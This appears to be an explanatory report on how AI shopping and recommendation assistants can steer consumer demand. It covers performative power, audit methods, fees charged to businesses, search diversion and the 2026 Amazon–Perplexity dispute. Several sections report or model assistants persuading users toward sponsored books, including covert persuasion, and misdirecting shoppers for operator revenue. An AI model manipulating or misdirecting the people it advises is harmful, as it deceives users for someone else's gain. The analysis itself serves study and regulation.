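An operator could run most of the following test before releasing an agent or updating its model. An outside tester could do the same with access to the agent and a mock shop.

1. Show the agent the same products in 1,000 random orders and count its purchases. If a product's true share is 20%, the result will usually be within about 2.5 points of it.
2. Randomly change prices, ratings, review counts and labels to find out what the agent responds to. Include requests from users with different budgets and tastes.
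3. Run the old and new versions of the model on the same pages. Report large changes in market share to sellers, along with the date of the update.
4. Put many copies of the agent into a market with realistic capacity and prices. Record first choices, completed purchases, prices and failed orders separately, since a seller can lose requests and still be full.
5. To separate a feedback loop from a shared preference, restart each market with ratings and sales records frozen, then again with the early lead given to a rival.
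6. Use at least ten different markets, and the same ten for every version of the agent. About three-quarters of the variation in the freight results came from differences between markets, so comparing versions within each market can roughly halve the margin of error.
7. Change one rule at a time, such as whether agents can see remaining capacity or how many sellers they see. Then let the sellers adjust their prices and descriptions, and check whether any improvement lasts.

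## Measuring how much demand an operator can move

A test in a mock shop can't show how many real customers an operator could redirect, because that also depends on how many people use the agent and how readily they follow it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, combine these factors in a formula for performative power, the largest average change in behaviour that an operator can cause by changing its system:

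P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over everyone in the population, and "sup" means choosing the change f that gives the largest result.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| U | The population | 10,000 people eating out this evening |
| F | The changes the operator could make | Any new set of suggestions |
| z(u) | What person u does now | The restaurant u goes to |
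| z_f(u) | What u would do after change f | The restaurant u would go to instead |
| dist | The distance between the two | 0 for the same restaurant, 1 for a different one |
| E | The average over chance | Some diners choose differently from day to day |

Suppose 40% of the diners ask an assistant and 60% of those go wherever it sends them. If the operator can send all 2,400 followers elsewhere, it changes 24% of destinations:

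(2,400 × 1 + 7,600 × 0) / 10,000 = 0.24

This is an upper limit if some followers would refuse a worse restaurant. An estimate based on one real change is a lower limit, since another change might move more people.

The result also depends on the distance measure. When Hardt and colleagues analyse recommendations, they add up the absolute changes in a person's probability of choosing each item. A diner who switches restaurants then counts twice, once for the restaurant they leave and once for the one they join, so the same example gives 0.48. Anyone comparing two operators needs to use the same measure for both.

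### One café's dependence

A citywide average can hide how much a particular business depends on the operator. Suppose two cafés each serve 200 of the 10,000 diners. One is beside the station, and 150 of its customers are visitors following the assistant. The other has mostly regulars and just ten customers who follow the assistant. The operator can take away 75% of the first café's customers but 5% of the second's.

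If the operator drops only the station café, it changes 150 destinations, or 1.5% of the city's total. A regulator would hardly notice this in the citywide figure, although it could close the café. The regulator should therefore also calculate the measure for each business's own customers. A café that depends on one operator for most of its trade may also find it hard to refuse if the operator asks for a fee.

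Market share doesn't measure this dependence, because people can consult an assistant without following its recommendations. The assistant in the example reaches 40% of diners. If a rival is consulted by 70% of diners but only a tenth of them follow it, it can change 7% of destinations. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) makes the same point about search engines, whose power over a website depends both on their share of its traffic and on how strongly their rankings affect clicks.

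Calculating market share also means deciding which services belong in the market. A regulator that overlooks a rival assistant will overstate the operator's share. A well-designed experiment avoids this mistake, because people who switch to the overlooked rival and still reach the same café don't count as moved.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. When a platform predicts that someone will like a video, it can make the prediction come true by putting the video at the top of the page. A forecast of light traffic can attract enough drivers to make the forecast wrong.

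An operator can therefore become more accurate by learning what people want or by steering what they do. If an assistant correctly predicts that Ann will eat at the noodle bar, it may have learned that she likes noodles, or it may have suggested nowhere else. Hardt and colleagues prove that an operator with little performative power can gain little accuracy from steering, as long as its prediction errors change smoothly with people's behaviour. Such an operator has to take people's behaviour largely as given, much as a small seller has to accept the market price.

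Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also review a theorem about retraining that resembles the loop-gain test. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to a stable model by at most εβ/γ. ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how strongly the training responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the training error rises away from its minimum. If the factor is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. The theorem requires a smooth error function with one clear minimum, which many modern neural networks lack.

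A stable model looks best on the data it produces, but another model might still do better. The three cafés are an example, because their raw clicks confirmed any starting order.

### Outside options, personalisation and competition

Hardt and colleagues study what raises or lowers performative power in a model where a firm accepts or rejects participants, who can spend resources on changing themselves to get accepted. For a fleet, the participants could be cafés that rewrite their menus to get on an assistant's list. The results would then concern power over businesses, though similar reasoning applies to diners.

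Suppose a place on the list is worth $1,000 a month to a café, and its best alternative is worth $700. The café will spend at most $300 a month to qualify. In general,

P ≤ 2L × (value of the service − value of the best alternative)

where L is the largest change that one dollar of spending can buy. The 2 allows for a café that has already spent $300 adapting to the current rule and would spend $300 on a different change under a new one. If the alternative is as good as the list, the operator has no power, even if it is a monopoly.

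Personalisation raises the measure because a single rule doesn't affect everyone equally. If the assistant sets one standard for all cafés, those that already meet it have no reason to change, and those far below it won't try. An operator that could set a separate rule for each café could push each one as far as that café was willing to go. Hardt and colleagues prove that this gives the measure its maximum value, assuming the operator can identify every participant and apply any rule it likes.

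Suppose half of the 2,400 followers accept only vegetarian restaurants and the other half accept only steakhouses. A single new suggestion can move 1,200 people, or 12% of the city's diners, while personal suggestions can move all 2,400.

Competition can reduce the measure to zero in the model, even with only two firms. The firms offer identical services, participants always choose the better offer, and neither firm will adopt a rule that loses money. Each firm ends up with the least demanding rule it can afford. If one then demands more, its participants go to the other.

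Real assistants are unlikely to meet these conditions. An assistant that remembers someone's tastes isn't identical to one that doesn't, and many people won't check a second answer. A café also has no useful outside option if every assistant leaves it out, as happened to most venues in the Bali audit.

In another version of the model, people divide evenly among many firms, so each firm's power shrinks as more firms enter. But if the firms collude, their combined power equals that of a monopoly. Four assistants that share the 2,400 followers equally could each change 6% of destinations, or a total of 24% if they acted together. Assistants that run on the same AI model might have a similar effect without any agreement, since one update could change all their suggestions.

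### Rearranging Google's results

The first experiment to directly measure performative power took place on search pages. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that rearranged people's results without help from the search companies. Each time a participant searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds and randomly chose either the original page or one of six altered versions. Three versions each swapped two of the top three results. The other three hid shopping boxes, hid both shopping boxes and advertisements, or hid both and also made a swap.

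From September 2023 to January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants. The researchers discarded pages the extension couldn't read reliably and each person's first four days, when knowing about the study might have changed their behavior. That left 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

Google's first result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%, and swapping it with the third reduced its share by 27 percentage points. Whichever result came first received the most clicks on average, but Google's original choice got more clicks there than its replacements did. The order therefore steered clicks and also reflected some real differences in relevance.

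The extension never added content, so the researchers estimated the effect of adding boxes and advertisements by comparing normal pages with pages where the extension had hidden them.

| Change on pages with a shopping box | Fall in clicks on the first result |
|---|---|
| Add the box | 23% |
| Add the box and advertisements | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add both and move the result down one place | 66% |

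These estimates are less certain than those for the swaps, because only 3.2% of the clicks came from pages with a shopping box. The researchers had also contacted the participants themselves rather than using a representative sample. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a two-place drop.

To estimate Google's power over a shopping comparison site, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suppose that 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and that the site was in one of the top two places for 70% of those visits. They take 66% as the effect on the first result and reduce it by a fifth as a cautious average for the two places:

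0.80 × 0.70 × (0.80 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30

Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. Using the 44% fall from a simple swap instead of the 66% fall lowers the estimate to about 20%.

### Changing what an assistant says

An assistant can also change how it describes each option, so a test that only reorders its list may miss much of the operator's power. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book using either a search page or an AI assistant. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so differences in book quality can't explain the results.

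| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
|---|---|
| High places in search results | 22.4% |
| First places in the assistant's list | 26.8% |
| Persuasion by the assistant | 61.2% |
| Persuasion, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Persuasion that the assistant tried to conceal | 40.7% |

Random choice would have given about 20%. An auditor who only reordered the assistant's list would therefore find an effect of about seven percentage points, while persuasion produced one of about 41. Few people noticed the persuasion, and the warning and labels did not reduce its effect significantly. But the stakes were low, since most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, and people may be harder to persuade about an expensive dinner.

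### Three methods for outsiders

The strongest method is to make random changes. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to doing this with browser extensions that edit a page before the user sees it. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used an extension to hide the AI summaries that Google places on some result pages. They recruited 1,065 people and sent a smaller group of them to Google's conversational search instead.

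The main comparison covered 70,132 searches over two weeks. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search with the summary visible and 0.61 times with it hidden, so the summaries reduced these clicks by about 38%. Summaries appeared on roughly 42% of searches, which made the reduction across all searches about 15%. On searches without a summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension only hid summaries.

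*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Unless summaries are shown or hidden at random, nobody can be sure that they caused the difference, because questions that trigger summaries might need fewer clicks anyway. This was probably a minor problem in Agarwal and Sen's sample, because searches with a hidden summary got almost as many clicks as searches that never triggered one.

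Outsiders can also estimate an operator's influence from a cutoff in a ranking. Suppose an assistant lists only restaurants that score at least 80. Restaurants scoring 79.9 and 80.1 are probably almost equally good, so if those just above the cutoff get many more customers, the list is probably the cause. Hardt and colleagues apply this idea to an earlier study of search advertisements, where first place brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing than second, an increase of 21%. The method requires access to the scores, and it fails if businesses can manipulate theirs to land just above the cutoff.

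A model update or a new feature can serve as a natural experiment if it reaches some places before others. Google introduced AI summaries in the US in May 2024, while most readers of German and French Wikipedia did not get them by default that year. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared about half a million English articles with their German versions and a similar number with their French ones. Search traffic to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to both. This method assumes that traffic to the different editions would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their similar trends before May support that assumption but can't prove it.

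### When people use several assistants

An experiment on one assistant can overstate how many people change where they go. Suppose 100 of its users would have visited a café, and hiding the café makes 50 of them pick somewhere else. If 20 of those 50 then find the café through another assistant and go there after all, the first assistant's log shows a loss of 50 customers, but the café loses only 30. An outsider should therefore measure visits across all services, not just clicks on one.

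Agarwal and Sen asked participants whether they had switched to another browser or device, and found no meaningful difference between the two main groups. But many of the people they sent to conversational search removed the extension or found ways around it, so avoidance can be a serious problem when a change is obvious.

Threshold estimates have a different weakness. If two assistants use the same star rating as a cutoff, a restaurant that reaches it appears on both lists at once. The jump in customers measures the two assistants' combined power, but an outsider could wrongly attribute it all to one operator.

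With updates, people who use other services make the effect look smaller. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, and Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide. If the summaries affected only American Google users, a 5.45% fall overall would mean a fall of about 15% among them:

0.0545 / (0.40 × 0.90) ≈ 0.15

The true figure may be lower, because Google brought the summaries to other countries in the following months. It would still be an average over searches with and without a summary.

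### When customers compete for tables

In statistics, interference occurs when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. *Operational Dosage* (2024) explains how limited capacity causes it, and a full restaurant is a simple example.

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant, and 6% of them normally ask for a table at a noodle bar with 60 seats. A promotion doubles that share to 12%. An experimenter shows the promotion to a random half of the users, and the noodle bar fills its seats by lottery if it gets too many requests.

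| Who sees the promotion | Requests | Customers seated |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 60 |
| Half of the users | 60 from those who see it, 30 from the rest | 40 and 20 |
| Everyone | 120 | 60 |

In the experiment, 8% of the group shown the promotion and 4% of the other group eat at the noodle bar, so the experimenter might predict that showing everyone the promotion would bring in 40 more customers. The true increase is zero, because the promotion only changes who gets the seats. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) describes this bias in ordinary platform experiments where customers compete for the same supply.

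Promoting random restaurants instead of choosing random customers can also mislead. On a quiet evening, each promoted restaurant might gain ten customers and each of the others lose ten. The measured difference would be 20 customers per restaurant, but promoting every restaurant might change nothing. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, randomising the scarcer side removes most of the bias. That would mean choosing random customers on a quiet Tuesday and random restaurants on a Friday when tables are scarce. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (Chawla and Syrgkanis, 2026) randomises both sides and corrects for interference using the pairs in which only the customer or only the supplier gets the change.

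Similar problems affect the other two methods. If the restaurant just above a ranking threshold fills up, its overflow may go to the one just below, so the difference in their customer numbers understates the demand the list created. If a model update drops a café and its ten lost customers go to the café chosen for comparison, the gap between the two changes by 20 instead of 10. Choosing comparison cafés in another neighbourhood reduces this error.

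A popularity loop is also a form of interference. Suppose a promotion immediately raises a café's share of visits by four percentage points among the users who see it. If the operator retrains one model on everyone's visits, the café will rise in the comparison group's lists too, and the gap between the groups won't show the extra growth. With a loop gain of 0.5, a permanent promotion to everyone would eventually raise the café's share by 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 points. To measure the full increase, an outsider would need separate areas with separately trained models, which usually requires the operator's help. Switching the whole fleet on alternate days, as Google did with its routing, can account for same-day crowding but not for a loop that takes months to build.

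### The ability to steer and the abuse of it

Performative power measures what an operator could do, so Hardt and colleagues suggest using it to identify markets that need closer investigation. In their view, showing harm requires separate evidence. Google's routing trial showed that the company had power over traffic, but it was hardly an abuse, since it made driving slightly faster.

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service by moving rival services down its search results and giving its own a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The browser experiment helps estimate how much traffic such changes can move, but it can't establish whether Google made them or why. Agarwal and Sen say that their study does not establish an antitrust violation and does not address market definition or whether Google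 unlawfully excluded competitors.

Suppose the station café falls from first place to fifth and loses half its customers. An experiment can show that the lower rank caused the loss. An investigator would then need the operator's records to learn whether the café fell because diners had started to prefer other places, because a new model read its reviews differently, or because a competitor had paid for a higher position.

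## Working out what control of demand is worth

When the station café drops lower on the assistant's list, its owner may offer to pay for a higher place, or the operator may ask for a fee. The amount depends on what each side would lose without a deal. The operator usually has the advantage if a similar café is nearby, because it can send the same diners there and few will mind.

### A weekly fee for one café

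Suppose a café gets 1,000 visits a week and earns a $6 margin on each, which is the price minus the cost of serving that customer. Rent and other fixed costs are $3,000 a week, leaving a profit of $3,000. The fleet directs 400 of the visits. If the fleet's operator drops the café from its lists and sends those customers next door, the café loses 400 × $6 = $2,400 a week and its profit falls to $600.

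The café would therefore pay anything up to $2,400 to stay listed. If the two sides split that stake equally, the fee is $1,200. When the operator would also lose something by dropping the café, an equal split of the gains from a deal gives

fee = (café's loss − operator's loss) / 2

| Situation | Café's weekly loss | Operator's weekly loss | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 customers go next door | $2,400 | $0 | $1,200 |
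| Half of the 400 would come anyway | $1,200 | $0 | $600 |
| Some users miss the café and stop using the assistant | $2,400 | $400 | $1,000 |
| The café is full and can replace 250 of the 400 from its queue | $900 | $0 | $450 |

In the third case, a $1,000 fee leaves the café $1,400 better off than without a deal. The operator also gains $1,400, which is the fee plus the $400 loss it avoids.

An equal split assumes that both sides are equally patient and skilled at bargaining. The operator can do better by making the cafés compete. If it offers all 400 customers to whichever café pays more, and the café next door has the same margin and enough room, bidding can push the price up to $2,400, which leaves the winner with no more than it would have earned without the fleet. The operator has less leverage on a busy Friday, when the café next door may be full.

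Fixed costs determine whether the café can survive a failed negotiation. With $4,000 of fixed costs instead of $3,000, it would make $2,000 a week with the fleet's customers and lose $400 without them. If it can leave its lease, it would close rather than run at a loss, so exclusion costs it $2,000 and the fee falls to $1,000. If it can't leave, exclusion still costs it $2,400.

Booking sites and delivery apps usually charge a commission on each order instead of a flat fee. The $1,200 fee equals $3 per directed visit, or 20% of a $15 bill. If half of those customers would have come anyway, a $3 commission on all 400 visits takes the whole $1,200 the listing is worth. The café's accounts would still show a $3 profit on every order, so the owner could easily miss that the listing adds nothing to total profit.

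### What a popularity loop adds

A popularity loop makes even a short exclusion expensive. Suppose the operator drops the café for one week and then goes back to ranking it by its visits. The missing visits lower its rank, so it loses more visits later. With a loop gain of 0.5, it loses 400 visits in the first week, 200 in the second, 100 in the third and about 800 in total. One week off the list therefore costs the café $4,800, compared with $2,400 without the loop, and the fee for avoiding it doubles from $1,200 to $2,400.

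With a gain of 0.8, the café loses 2,000 visits, worth $12,000. Half of that, $6,000, is twice its weekly profit, so it could pay that amount only in instalments. If the gain is above 1, the café might never recover its place.

The loop also raises the fee for a café that it favours, which can discourage the owner from expanding. If the directed visits grow from 400 to 600 a week, the café has $3,600 at stake each week, and an equal split raises the fee by $600, to $1,800. Suppose the extra 200 customers need new tables that cost $700 a week. These customers bring in $1,200, but after the fee increase the café would lose $100 a week by buying the tables. If the fee stayed the same, it would gain $500 a week.

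*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) covers a similar loop between AI companies. Radsch argues that firms with widely used services can keep collecting data from them, improve the services and strengthen their position. Radsch also describes a dispute about how long such a lead lasts. It may fade if people use several services or if each extra piece of data adds less than the last. Dominance is more likely when a service learns both from each user's own history and from other users, as many recommenders do.

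### Sending shoppers to the wrong shop first

A fee is only one way to profit from control of demand. An operator that earns money from every shop visit may also want people to visit more shops than they need to. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models an intermediary that knows which of two shops each person prefers. It sends each person to their favourite first with probability q, which it announces in advance. Anyone sent to the other shop first visits it and then goes on to their favourite.

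If a visit to the favourite is worth H, a visit to the other shop is worth L, and each visit costs the person c in time and effort, they use the service when

c ≤ (H + (1 − q) × L) / (2 − q)

Lowering q sends more people to the second shop, but it also drives away those who find searching most costly.

For example, suppose H is $10, L is $2, and the cost of a visit is spread evenly between $0 and $12 across 1,200 people. The operator earns $1 when someone visits their favourite shop and $3 when they visit the other one.

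| | Favourite always first (q = 1) | Favourite first half the time (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| People using the service | 1,000 | 733 |
| Visits to the favourite shop | 1,000 | 733 |
| Visits to the other shop | 200 | 467 |
| Operator's revenue | $1,600 | $2,133 |
| Shoppers' total benefit after search costs | $5,200 | $4,133 |

The operator loses more than a quarter of its users but still earns a third more. If the payments were reversed, with the favourite shop paying $3 and the other paying $1, the operator would earn more by always sending people to their favourite first.

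Charging users for access can also remove the motive to give poor directions, because the operator loses a fee whenever a user leaves. If the operator in the example charged each user $3, and nobody could reach the shops without its service, it would earn $3,400 with accurate directions and $3,233 with poor ones. *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) reaches the same general conclusion, that platforms with access fees have weaker incentives to divert people. The effect is smaller for a restaurant assistant, since diners can walk to a café without it and would refuse a high fee.

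The working paper gives two more motives. An operator that charges every shop the same fee has to keep it low enough for the less popular shop to join, and diverting shoppers there allows a higher fee. An operator can also use diversion to bring prices down, because diverted shoppers care less about what the shop sells and are more sensitive to its price. The abstract of the published version, Hagiu and Jullien's *Why do intermediaries divert search?* (2011), keeps the price motive and the original one about revenue per visitor.

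With fixed prices and a fixed set of shops, diverting shoppers always harms them. They may gain overall if diversion lowers prices enough or brings in enough trade for a quiet shop to open. But the two shops in the model aren't substitutes, and people can buy from both. Someone going out to dinner will usually eat at only one restaurant, even if the assistant sends them to the wrong one first. The model therefore fits an afternoon of shopping better than it fits an agent that makes one booking.

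### An assistant that owns one of the cafés

*A Model of Biased Intermediation* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2019) studies an intermediary that belongs to one of two competing sellers. Some customers compare the sellers for themselves, and the rest follow the intermediary. The intermediary favours its own seller by misdirecting customers who would only mildly prefer the rival.

In an example of their model, two cafés are at opposite ends of a street. Customers live evenly along the street, and walking its whole length costs them the equivalent of $6. For simplicity, the cafés have no costs. Half of the customers follow an assistant that belongs to café A. If the assistant is honest, both cafés charge $6 and each gets half the customers.

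Now suppose the assistant also sends its followers to A if they live up to a fifth of the street's length past the point where B becomes the better choice. A can count on these extra customers, so it raises its price to $6.40, and B cuts its price to $5.60 to win some back. A gets 53% of customers. One customer in ten goes to A when B would have been better, and these customers are $1.20 worse off on average.

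Per 1,000 customers, A earns $413 more, B earns $387 less, and customers as a group lose about $93. B couldn't profitably pay the operator enough to be honest, because A gains more from the bias than B loses. De Cornière and Taylor show that bias always raises the sellers' combined profit in their model.

They call this case conflict, because a café gives its customers a better deal mainly by accepting a smaller margin. Bias always hurts consumers under conflict, but they can gain from it under congruence, where a better product also earns the seller a higher margin. One example of congruence is a website funded by advertising, if advertisers pay more to appear beside better articles.

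Congruence can also occur when quality has a large fixed cost. Suppose a better kitchen costs a café $500 a week, makes each meal worth $1.50 more to customers, and lets the café charge $1 more. With 400 customers, the higher price brings in $400, which doesn't cover the kitchen. If an operator steers 200 more people there, the higher price brings in $600 and the café buys the kitchen. All 600 customers then gain 50 cents each, or $300 in total. If the 200 steered customers each lose $1 of value by not going to the café they preferred, customers still gain $100 overall.

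That gain could disappear if the rival café, with fewer customers, spends less on its food. When sellers in the model choose both price and quality, consumers gain from bias only if quality is cheap enough to provide and competition is intense enough. Cafés that compete mainly on price are closer to the harmful case.

### What position has been worth elsewhere

Companies have paid large sums to be the default option. De Cornière and Taylor cite press reports that Google paid $300 million to be the default search engine in the Firefox browser and $1 billion for similar rights on Apple's products. The browser and phone makers controlled the demand, and Google paid for it as a seller. They also cite a 2018 Forbes report that 85% of Amazon customers choose the Amazon product it recommends when they shop by voice. Some of those customers would have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure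 how many people Amazon could steer.

Popular sellers can negotiate much better terms. Shopping malls often give discounted rents to large "anchor" stores, because those stores attract the crowds that smaller shops depend on. Hagiu and Jullien also describe Roppongi Hills, a Tokyo complex whose architects laid it out like a maze so that visitors would come across lesser-known shops and restaurants. Some corporate tenants complained that the layout confused their prospective employees.

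Sellers can end up paying higher commissions without any change in the ranking. Suppose two similar hotels each pay a booking site 15% of a $100 room, and each raises its offer to 20% to get above the other. The order stays the same because their offers still match, but the site earns another $5 on every booking. De Cornière and Taylor describe a model by Teh and Wright with this outcome, in which the advice remains unbiased and customers bear the cost through higher prices. An auditor who looked only for unfair rankings would miss this added cost.

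Authorities have disagreed about when an operator may favour its own services. Before the European Commission fined Google over its shopping results, the US Federal Trade Commission and the High Court of England and Wales had both declined to penalise it for related practices. In the English case, the map company Streetmap objected to Google always showing its own map for location searches and wanted it to choose the map provider at random. The court worried that such a rule would limit Google's ability to favour the best product.

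An operator can also use its bargaining power for its customers' benefit. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI adviser biases its recommendations to push a monopolist's price down. In the café example, the operator could demand a $1.20 price cut instead of a $1,200 fee. If the number of visits stayed at 1,000, the café would give up the same amount, but its customers would get the money.

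### Fees and terms of AI shopping services in late 2026

AI shopping services are starting to handle payment as well as advice. WTOP News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT in June so that the chatbot could shop and pay for its users. On November 13, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, buy things for users. At first, only a limited number of adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US can use it, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026).

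OpenAI isn't taking a cut of these purchases for now. Owen (2026), in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue*, cites a CNBC report that the purchases could eventually become a new source of revenue, and sees the launch as a way to build relationships with merchants and card networks. If Hagiu and Jullien's reasoning applies, OpenAI also has less reason to divert the first users than it would with a free service, because they already pay for a subscription.

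The lack of a fee is weak evidence of what OpenAI could charge later, because most merchants currently have little at stake. Agent orders over the Black Friday weekend were equal to about $1 of every $2,000 that passed through Stripe. At that rate, a shop with $1 million in sales would get $500 from agents. With a 30% margin, it would lose at most $150 by refusing them, so splitting that amount equally with OpenAI gives a fee of $75. If agents handled a fifth of the shop's sales and all of those customers would otherwise go elsewhere, it would have $60,000 at stake and the fee would be $30,000.

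*Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that AI shopping orders on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, have risen 15-fold. Jarboe also describes tests in which the company QAwerk found that checkouts, product data and refunds weren't ready for agents.

Merchants may also have to provide data to be visible. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's shopping results are drawing more of their product picks from sources connected to product feeds. A feed is a regularly updated file listing a shop's products, prices and stock availability. Feeds can help an agent avoid recommending sold-out products, but they also give the operator a detailed view of what merchants offer. Small shops may find feeds harder to maintain than large shops do.

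Advertising could eventually be worth more than a fee for being listed. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, about seven more people per 100 chose sponsored books when the assistant listed them first, and about 41 more did when the assistant tried to persuade them. At a $6 margin per sale, first place would be worth roughly $400 to sponsors per 1,000 shoppers, and persuasion roughly $2,500. An operator that promises never to sell persuasion therefore gives up much more than one that only keeps advertising out of its rankings.

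### Amazon, Perplexity and access to the shop

Agents can also take control of demand away from a shop that ranks its own products. In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon. A customer who delegates a purchase to it may never look at Amazon's recommendations. Amazon launched its own AI agents the same year.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow the company's AI products into its store. Much of the dispute is about whether the agent has to identify itself. Browsers normally send websites a short description of themselves, called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the Assistant. Amazon could have used such a string to block the Assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's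 string after Amazon first blocked it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. An appeals court put the injunction on hold and cancelled it on August 4, 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the court said Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers. The Assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool.

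Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity should be responsible for what it does. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address and payment details. The judges didn't fully accept either side's comparisons with earlier cases. They also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

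Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

The ruling gives agents less freedom than it may seem to. It concerns a preliminary injunction, and the case went back to the lower court. The reasoning depends on the Assistant working through a browser on the customer's own machine, so a court might rule differently on an agent that visits Amazon from its operator's servers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, points out that Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. The ruling also doesn't require a shop to make its site easy for agents to use, and Owen's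 November article still describes Amazon as a merchant that blocks agents.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect platforms' decisions to admit or exclude rival agents to affect both competition and who gains from AI shopping. One of the five authors works for Amazon, though the paper says it doesn't represent the company's views.

A famous shop can afford to block agents more easily than a little-known one. Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent for something that a shop sells at a $6 margin. If the shop is famous, perhaps 700 of them will go to its site themselves when the agent can't, so blocking costs it 300 sales, or $1,800. If only 200 would seek out a little-known shop, blocking costs that shop 800 sales, or $4,800. The agent's operator also loses more when the famous shop blocks it, since its users will notice that the shop is missing.

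### What keeps the fee down

Having several assistants lowers a café's total fees only if customers who aren't shown the café by one assistant would find it another way. If none would, and four assistants each direct 100 of its 400 visits, each can cause a $600 loss by omitting the café and can charge $300 not to. The café still pays $1,200 in total. If 40% of the customers who aren't shown the café by one assistant find it on another, the total falls to $720.

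Competition between operators may not make their advice more accurate either. In Hagiu and Jullien's analysis, competition improves accuracy if every shop is available through every assistant and each customer uses only one, because the assistants then compete for customers. If each shop joins only one assistant and customers use several, the assistants compete for shops instead, and may divert customers as much as a monopoly would, or more. Exclusive deals between shops and assistants could therefore be bad for customers, even in a market with many assistants.

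Direct customers help the café more reliably. If it offers $1 off to people who book directly, and 100 of the fleet's 400 customers switch, the discount costs $100 a week. But the café's stake falls from $2,400 to $1,800 and the fee from $1,200 to $900, so it saves $200 a week, provided its existing direct customers don't claim the discount too.

The operator loses more by dropping a café with a distinctive product. If dropping a famous café would cost the operator $2,400 as well, the fee falls to zero. If it would cost more, the operator should pay the café. Reddit, whose users constantly produce new discussions, was in a similar position. Radsch reports that Reddit made $60 million deals with both OpenAI and Google for access to its data. Few cafés have anything so hard to replace, although a restaurant that people travel across the city to visit might avoid paying.

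Another tactic, which Hadfield and Koh mention, is to delegate bargaining to someone less eager to reach a deal. This often gets better terms, and an AI agent's preferences are easier to choose than a human negotiator's. A café could instruct its agent to reject any fee above $800. But if the operator's agent is told to reject anything below $1,000, the two agents will not reach a deal, even though both sides would have gained from one.

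Sellers can also refuse to pay as a group. Suppose ten similar cafés in one district each get 400 visits from the fleet. The operator can drop any one of them at no cost, so each pays $1,200. If all ten leave, the operator has nowhere nearby to send people. Perhaps half of the 4,000 customers would then find the cafés themselves, so the cafés would lose $12,000 in total. The operator might lose $5,000 as users gave up on it. If the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, the total fee is $3,500, or $350 per café.

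Each café would be tempted to break the agreement, because if it alone stayed listed, it could get as many of the fleet's customers as it had room for. Competition law may also forbid the agreement, and there is good reason to be careful about allowing it, since ten cafés that can agree on what to pay an operator could also agree on what to charge for coffee.

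## Choosing a correction and checking that it works

Cafés that negotiate together might pay a lower fee, but the crowd would stay where it was. An operator or a city that wants to spread the crowd out should first find out what causes the crowding, because a correction for one cause usually does little about another.

| Main cause of the crowd | Correction that fits | Correction that tends to fail |
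|---|---|---|
| Agents share a preference | Tell agents more about their own users, or mix models with different favourites | Retraining on more visits |
| The fleet learns from visits it caused | Exploration, or less weight on popularity in the ranking | Keeping longer records of visits |
| Agents can't see which places are full | Show remaining capacity after every booking | Listing more businesses |
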